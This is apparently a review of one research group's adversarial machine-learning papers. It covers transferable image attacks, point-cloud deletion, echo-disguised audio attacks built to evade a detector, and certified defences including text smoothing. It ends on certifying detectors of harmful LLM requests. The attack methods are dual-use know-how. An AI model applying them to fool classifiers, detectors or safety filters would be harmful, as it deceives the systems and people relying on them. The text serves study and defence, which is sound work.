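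Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 12.8 points against defences. Their results table supports that figure only if one uses the better of FIA and the combined attack for each pair. FIA alone gained 5.1 points on average, nearly all of it from adversarial examples made on VGG-16.

The choice of source model mattered about as much as the choice of attack. The plain momentum attack reached 80.3% on Inception-v3 from VGG-16, close to the 81.1% that FIA reached from Inception-ResNet-v2. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller, simpler models make better sources because attacks are more likely to get stuck on larger ones. "Simpler" fits better than "smaller", since VGG-16 has far fewer layers than ResNet-152 but more than twice as many parameters. An attacker can also use several source models at once. With two ResNets and two VGGs, FIA succeeded 75.8% of the time against the hardest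 defence, compared with 68.2% for the best rival attack.

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, which tests how much each part of a method matters, to compare three ways of disturbing the feature maps. The first changed them as much as possible in any direction, the second weighted them by the gradient from the unmasked image, and the third weighted them by the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient worked best by a wide margin in every case they charted. This is good evidence that averaging is responsible for the improvement, whichever explanation of transfer is right.

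They also found that blanking half the pixels destroyed too much of the image, that gains levelled off at about 30 copies, and that middle layers worked best. They chose the masking rate and layer by checking success rates against target models, which a real black-box attacker may be unable to do. They used a masking rate of 10% instead of 30% against defences, so the attacker also has to guess whether the target has been adversarially trained. All twelve targets were convolutional networks, so the experiments don't show how well FIA transfers to vision transformers, which have since become common.

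### Choosing the wrong label in advance

Targeted attacks transfer between models much less easily than untargeted ones. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues used PGD to make targeted examples on VGG-19. Almost all of them worked on VGG-19, but only 0.18% worked on DenseNet-121. Their own method, the Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack (TTAA), had a 95.13% success rate on DenseNet-121 with examples made on VGG-19.

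TTAA trains a generator network to produce the perturbations. The generator takes any image and outputs a change of at most 16/255 per pixel, which should make other models classify the image as a chosen target, such as a goose. Two more networks evaluate the result during training.

The "label discriminator" is simply the source model, with its weights fixed. It classifies the altered image and a real photograph of a goose, and the label loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

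L_label = KL(P_adv ‖ P_goose) + KL(P_goose ‖ P_adv)

The "feature discriminator" is a small network that receives feature maps from a middle layer of the source model. It estimates the probability, D, that they came from a real goose. It learns to tell real from altered images by minimising

L_D = −log D(r_goose) − log(1 − D(r_adv))

where r stands for the feature maps. (The expanded formula in the paper swaps the two cases, evidently by mistake.) Meanwhile the generator minimises L_label − log D(r_adv), so it improves by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for geese. This is the same contest as in a generative adversarial network, a standard method for making realistic images, except that it takes place partly in the source model's features.

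During training, Wang and colleagues also delete random squares from the perturbation to stop the generator from concentrating the effective parts in one region. In an ablation on three pairs of models, attacks trained with the label loss alone transferred worst. Adding the feature loss improved transfer a good deal, and deleting squares improved it further.

Training the generator takes 50,000 images and 1,300 photographs of the target class, and each new target class requires a new generator. Once trained, it can alter any image in a single pass, without computing gradients. The results below are averages over only three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. Each cell gives TTAA's success rate in percent, followed by that of the best competing method.

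| Target model | From VGG-19 | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.0 / 85.4 | 89.0 / 76.5 | 72.8 / 59.6 |
| VGG-19 | – | 83.3 / 71.8 | 72.5 / 66.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2 / 74.0 | – | 81.7 / 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 67.6 / 67.1 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 70.1 / 75.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.1 / 87.7 | 90.5 / 84.7 | – |
| DenseNet-201 | 89.3 / 86.2 | 92.3 / 88.2 | 91.6 / 90.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 31.7 / 75.0 | 56.7 / 52.7 | 35.4 / 56.1 |

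TTAA won in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its worst result was from VGG-19 to SqueezeNet, a very small network, where it scored 31.68% against 74.96% for DRA, a method that pushes images away from their original data distribution. TTAA's average lead over the best rival is about five points without SqueezeNet and less than one point with it.

Wang and colleagues discuss the SqueezeNet results only where TTAA did well. They compare TTAA's score of 56.71% when transferring from ResNet-50 to SqueezeNet with at most 4.22% for attacks designed to be untargeted, although DRA scored 52.65% on the same pair of models.

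In a harder test, the attacker's images came from a collection of paintings, which was also used to train the source model, while the target models were trained on ImageNet. TTAA beat the only other attack tested, TTP, in 17 of 18 pairs of source and target models, but success rates were lower. The exception was the headline pair, VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, where TTAA fell from 95.13% to 39.12% and TTP reached 42.54%. The attacker still had some ImageNet data, because Wang and colleagues say they collected the target-class photographs in the same way as before, which means from ImageNet. Their description of this attacker as having no access to the target's data is therefore not quite right.

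### Point clouds and speech

Some of the group's attacks target point clouds, the lists of surface points that 3D scanners produce. An attacker can delete points instead of making small changes to pixels, but trying every combination of deletions would take far too long, and a deletion has no gradient. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, avoided both problems by moving points to the centre of the cloud. A point there gives almost no information about the object's shape, so moving it should have nearly the same effect as deleting it. In a check on thousands of pairs of clouds, the classifier gave the same label either way more than 95% of the time.

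Sliding has a gradient. If r is a point's distance from the centre, each point gets the score

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r²

and a high score means that removing the point should raise the loss. The attacker deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points in this way had the following effect on accuracy for ModelNet40, a set of 3D models of everyday objects.

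| Classifier | 200 random points deleted | 200 chosen points deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | about 88% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

DGCNN held up best, probably because it also uses the relations between neighbouring points, which makes up for some of the missing ones. When the lowest-scoring points were deleted instead, PointNet's accuracy rose to 91.4%, so the scores seem to measure what they should. But the high-scoring points that the attack deletes tend to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistook some of the remaining clouds for other objects. In those cases the classifier's answer may be reasonable, and the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

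Audio attacks have the opposite difficulty, because people easily hear added noise. If the attacker hides the noise below the threshold of hearing, a defender can filter it out. In *AdvReverb*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) disguised the perturbation as the echo of a room. An impulse response is a recording of how a room responds to a short, sharp sound, and applying it to clean speech makes the speech seem to come from that room. The attacker starts from a real impulse response and cuts the speech into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. The attacker gives each phoneme its own slightly altered response and adjusts these responses by gradient descent until the system gives the chosen output. A penalty keeps the altered responses close to the real one.

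With full access to the models, AdvReverb succeeded 99% of the time against a keyword detector, 97% against a speaker-identification system and 95% against a speech recogniser. Thirty volunteers tried to tell the altered recordings from recordings with ordinary echo, over a loudspeaker and over earphones. Their equal error rate was 0.37, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The attack is therefore hard to notice where a listener expects an echo, but the echo itself might seem odd in a recording that should be clean.

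An existing detector caught most of these recordings, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When Chen and colleagues designed the attack to evade that detector, the figure fell to between 0.55 and 0.73. Without access to the models' internals, AdvReverb still succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, but it needed 2,300 to 63,103 queries per recording and the sound quality was worse. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a 2026 paper on hiding commands in music, still identifies stealth against black-box systems in the physical world as the weak point of earlier audio attacks.

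### Links to the survey

The survey describes DAA and the point-cloud attack, which both came before it. The later attacks FIA, TTAA and AdvReverb share two of the survey's themes, transfer between models and attacks that work outside the computer, but none of them cites it. TTAA cites FIA, and AdvReverb cites the loudspeaker attack by Yakura and Sakuma, which the survey also covers.

Zhan Qin and Ren are the only survey authors on the FIA paper, and Ren is the only one on the TTAA and AdvReverb papers. FIA builds most directly on other groups' attacks on feature maps, and its reasoning starts from the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, which the survey left out.

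## What defences has the group proposed, and do they hold?

In 2018 Ren and two co-authors proposed a faster substitute for adversarial training, but it was much weaker than its best results suggested. In 2023 Ren co-authored a certified defence for text classifiers, which gives guarantees mostly against small changes. Another 2023 paper uses adversarial perturbations to stop thieves from rebuilding people's faces from stolen data.

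### Soft quantization

In *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), Zheng, Chen and Ren answered their own question with "Probably No". Their defence adds one layer in front of the network, which rounds each pixel to one of a few values so that most small changes disappear. Ordinary rounding has no usable gradient, and attackers had already broken defences built on it, so the layer rounds smoothly:

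S(x) = k/K + (1/K) · sigmoid( α · (x − (2k + 1)/(2K)) )

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, K is the number of steps, and k is the index of the step containing x, counting from 0. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply it rises. With K = 1, the setting for MNIST, pixels below 0.5 become almost exactly 0 and the rest almost exactly 1. With K = 2, the setting for CIFAR-10, the layer outputs values very close to 0, 0.5 or 1, with jumps at 0.25 and 0.75.

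The network then trains on ordinary images with random noise added, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. This saves time because training doesn't require running PGD.

Zheng and colleagues justify the method with an approximation. A PGD step of size a raises the loss by roughly a times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so after several steps

L(x′) ≈ L(x) + a · Σₜ ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

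Adversarial training keeps the left side small. A model with a low ordinary loss and small gradients everywhere should then be about as robust as an adversarially trained one. By the chain rule, the slope of S is a factor in the gradient, and that slope is nearly zero except close to the jumps. Training on noisy images should flatten the network's response there.

The layer's output is constant almost everywhere, but the approximation breaks down at the jumps, where a small change in input causes a large change in output. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a pixel from 0.24 to 0.27, which changes the layer's output from 0 to 0.5. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker could push about one in eight of them across a jump.

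PGD misses these changes because it has no slope to follow. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the sigmoid's slope two grey levels from a jump is about e⁻²⁰⁰. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which round a value that small to zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues knew that their layer masked gradients, so they also tried an attack that approximates the hidden gradient. They adapted it from the attack that Athalye and colleagues had used on rounding defences. The table shows accuracy under attack.

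| Data | Budget | Soft quantization, PGD | Soft quantization, approximate gradient | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.49% | 87.32% | about 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.01% | 34.43% | 46.62% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 32.58% | 22.58% | not tested |

The CIFAR-10 results clearly show gradient masking. An attack using the model's exact gradient should do at least as well as one using a rough substitute, but the substitute lowered accuracy by another 44 points. The 78.01% therefore mostly reflects how well the layer masks its gradient. Adversarially trained models have no such layer, so the two attacks are identical against them. Zheng and colleagues call their models "comparable" to adversarially trained ones, but their CIFAR-10 model was 12 points worse.

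Even 34.43% may be too high. Athalye and colleagues had replaced a defence only when computing the gradient, but Zheng and colleagues say they removed the layer altogether, made adversarial examples on the network without it, and then used these on the full model. This is a transfer attack from a network that was trained on rounded images but now receives unrounded ones. A better test would keep the layer and use a gentler slope only when computing the gradient.

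The MNIST result is closer to that of adversarial training, but MNIST suits rounding unusually well. More than 80% of its pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are close enough to 0.5 for an attacker to push them past it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already rounded MNIST images to pure black and white for an ordinary model, which kept 88.6% accuracy under a white-box attack. The soft layer and the noise may have added little to what rounding achieves alone.

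The best argument for soft quantization is its speed. Training took about five minutes on MNIST, compared with two hours for adversarial training, and nine hours on CIFAR-10, compared with more than three days. On ImageNet, training with soft quantization took less than two days. Zheng and colleagues estimated that adversarial training on ImageNet would take over 1,500 days on one graphics processor, so they had no adversarially trained model to compare theirs with. Xie and colleagues trained one in the same year with less than a fifth of that processor time.

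In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues introduced a better shortcut. Using single-step FGSM examples from random starting points, they trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes that kept 45% accuracy under PGD. Zheng and colleagues had suggested adding FGSM examples as a future improvement. They were right that training didn't need PGD, but the shortcut that worked still used adversarial examples.

### Randomized smoothing

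The group's certified defence uses randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top label and the runner-up have probabilities pA and pB. Then no change with an L2 length below

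R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise of 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. A change of length 0.3 then lowers the top label's share from 0.9 to 0.75, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, level with the runner-up.

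This proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it avoids the loose layer-by-layer bounds of earlier certified methods. But the radius is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker who changes them all equally within an L2 radius of 0.64 can change each by just under 3/255, well below the usual 8/255.

### Text-CRS

Gaussian noise suits pixels, but words have no natural numerical distance between them. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) address this by representing a text as two tables of numbers. One holds an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, and the other records the order of the words. Every edit changes one or both tables, and each type of edit has its own noise and radius.

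| Edit | Random noise | What the radius limits | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Swaps in synonyms, favouring close ones | Total rank of the synonyms used | 85.5% | 92.0% |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Total number of places that words move | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Insertion | Shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings | L2 distance between old and new embeddings | 85.3% | 92.9% |
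| Deletion | Shuffles the text and blanks out words | Number of deleted words | 88.7% | 93.3% |

The last two columns show certified accuracy, the share of texts that the smoothed model labels correctly and with a certificate. BERT is a pretrained language model, and an LSTM is an older, smaller type of network. The figures are for the best of three noise levels, averaged over news articles (AG's News), Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews, with 500 texts from each. On these datasets, undefended LSTMs averaged 89.3% accuracy and undefended BERT models averaged 93.2%.

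The radius for substitution is the larger of two numbers:

(1/2e) · ln(pA/pB) and −(1/e) · ln(1 − pA + pB)

where e is 5 divided by the number of synonyms on the list. With 50 synonyms and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 16. An attacker could replace 16 words with their closest synonyms, or four words with their fourth-closest, and the label would stay the same.

The top label's probability, pA, can't be computed exactly, so Zhang and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to find the top label and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is 0.99993, which limits the Gaussian radius to about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation.

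The certified accuracies are close to the undefended ones partly because there is no minimum radius, so a text counts even if its certificate allows hardly any change. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. The insertion certificates are especially narrow. For BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions from the five closest words, but only 11% from the fifty closest. The guarantee usually won't cover an attacker who can insert any word.

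The certificate doesn't cover misspellings or rewritten sentences either, although Zhang and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to both. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even in cases where the label should change. For example, if a review says a film is "not good", a model certified against one deletion must give the same label when "not" is deleted.

The proof for reordering also has a gap. It assumes that each word's position shifts randomly and independently, but the method shuffles words in groups, so one word's position depends on the others'. The guarantee may well carry over, but the paper doesn't explain why it would.

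The main rival was SAFER, an earlier method that certifies substitutions only. Text-CRS beat it in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. It also beat CISS, another substitution defence, in eight of nine. (The paper says it won every time.)

Zhang and colleagues also report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five published attacks, "a 64% improvement". Most of that gap arises because SAFER is scored as zero on the four attacks it was never meant to certify. On the substitution attack, the two methods scored 88.0% and 86.5%. The attacks also targeted undefended models, so the 81.7% measures resistance to transferred examples. An attacker who targeted the smoothed model might do better, at least outside the certified radius.

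### Perturbations that protect faces

Many face-recognition systems store features, the numbers that a network computes from a photograph, instead of the photograph. But someone who steals the features can train another network to turn them back into a face. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features*, try to prevent this with AdvFace, a method that adds an adversarial perturbation to the features before the server stores them.

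The server first trains a reconstruction network, the "shadow model", on public photographs. When a user's features arrive, the shadow model reconstructs a face from them, and the system extracts fresh features from that face. AdvFace then runs 40 steps of PGD on the fresh features to make the shadow model's next reconstruction as bad as possible. The method relies on transferability, meaning that a perturbation that disrupts the shadow model must also disrupt the thief's unknown network.

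AdvFace held up in the experiments. Wang and colleagues tested three shadow model designs against three reconstruction network designs, and the reconstructed faces were poor in every combination. They also fed reconstructed faces back into the recognition system to see whether a thief could log in as the victim. On LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, this worked 97.40% of the time without protection and 4.03% of the time with AdvFace. Random noise of a similar size lowered the success rate only to 94.73%. On two harder collections, the success rates with AdvFace were 18.43% and 16.67%.

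Recognition accuracy on LFW fell from 98.13% to 96.43%, or to 97.78% if the operator retrained the server's part of the network on the altered features. This loss of accuracy is small relative to the protection gained, if the protection lasts.

AdvFace's protection may not last against an attacker who knows about it. The attackers in the threat model train on ordinary features, but they also have access to the feature extractor. Such an attacker could build a shadow model, run AdvFace on public photographs, and train a new reconstruction network on the altered features. Those features still identify people with over 96% accuracy, so they must retain much information about the face. Testing against this attacker would be equivalent to the adaptive attacks that broke many defences in 2018.

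### Recent papers and the survey

Ren co-authored two further papers on robustness in 2025, according to dblp's list of his publications, *Kui Ren 0001*. *Vanilla Feature Distillation* aims to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in adversarial training, and *Robust Representation Consistency Model* applies randomized smoothing to images. Other recent defences, including *REFINE* (2025) and *STEP* (2026), deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, like the Trojan patch in the survey. *STEP* perturbs audio recordings in two ways and looks for the instability typical of a trigger.

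Neither Text-CRS nor AdvFace cites the 2020 survey, and Ren is the only survey author on either paper. Soft quantization predates the survey. Text-CRS addresses a problem the survey emphasised, the lack of certified defences for large models, but it builds on Cohen's theorem and earlier work on text.

### The survey's verdict today

Adversarial training, the only heuristic defence that had remained effective by 2020, is still the basis of the strongest defences. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests an attack on models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The paper divides defences applied during training into four categories, including special architectures and ensembles, and finds that all four rely on adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) rates adversarial training the most effective empirical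 defence, but warns that empirical defences may fail against unfamiliar attacks.

Results have improved since the survey. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with about 44% for Madry's model at the same perturbation budget. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the best models that year kept roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 22.58% for soft quantization. Part of the progress came from extra training images, many of them synthetic, which supports the survey's suggestion that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

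The survey's criticism of the computation required is now only half right. Wong's method achieves moderate robustness with little computation, but the highest scores still take a great deal. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness rises slowly with computing power. They predicted that it would level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show the original object, so people misclassify them too.

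Certification has changed more, because randomized smoothing can handle ImageNet and the certified methods in the survey could not. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the most scalable method, but notes that it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. If a model took one second to answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours. Smoothing also needs a fixed set of labels to vote on, while vision-language models write free text. The paper therefore adds a classifier that sorts the answers, and calculates how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples.

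For language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o. The detector's average certified radius is 2.02 under L0, so an attacker can change about two tokens (words or parts of words) without altering the result. Changing only a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and the paper estimates that the certified limit is fairly close to the point where a human reader would see a different meaning.

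These certificates cover a detector or a sorted set of answers. For models that combine images and text, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certification works best on single components, such as the image encoder. Certifying the whole path from input to written answer remains difficult, so current guarantees do not cover most attacks that make a model ignore its safety rules.
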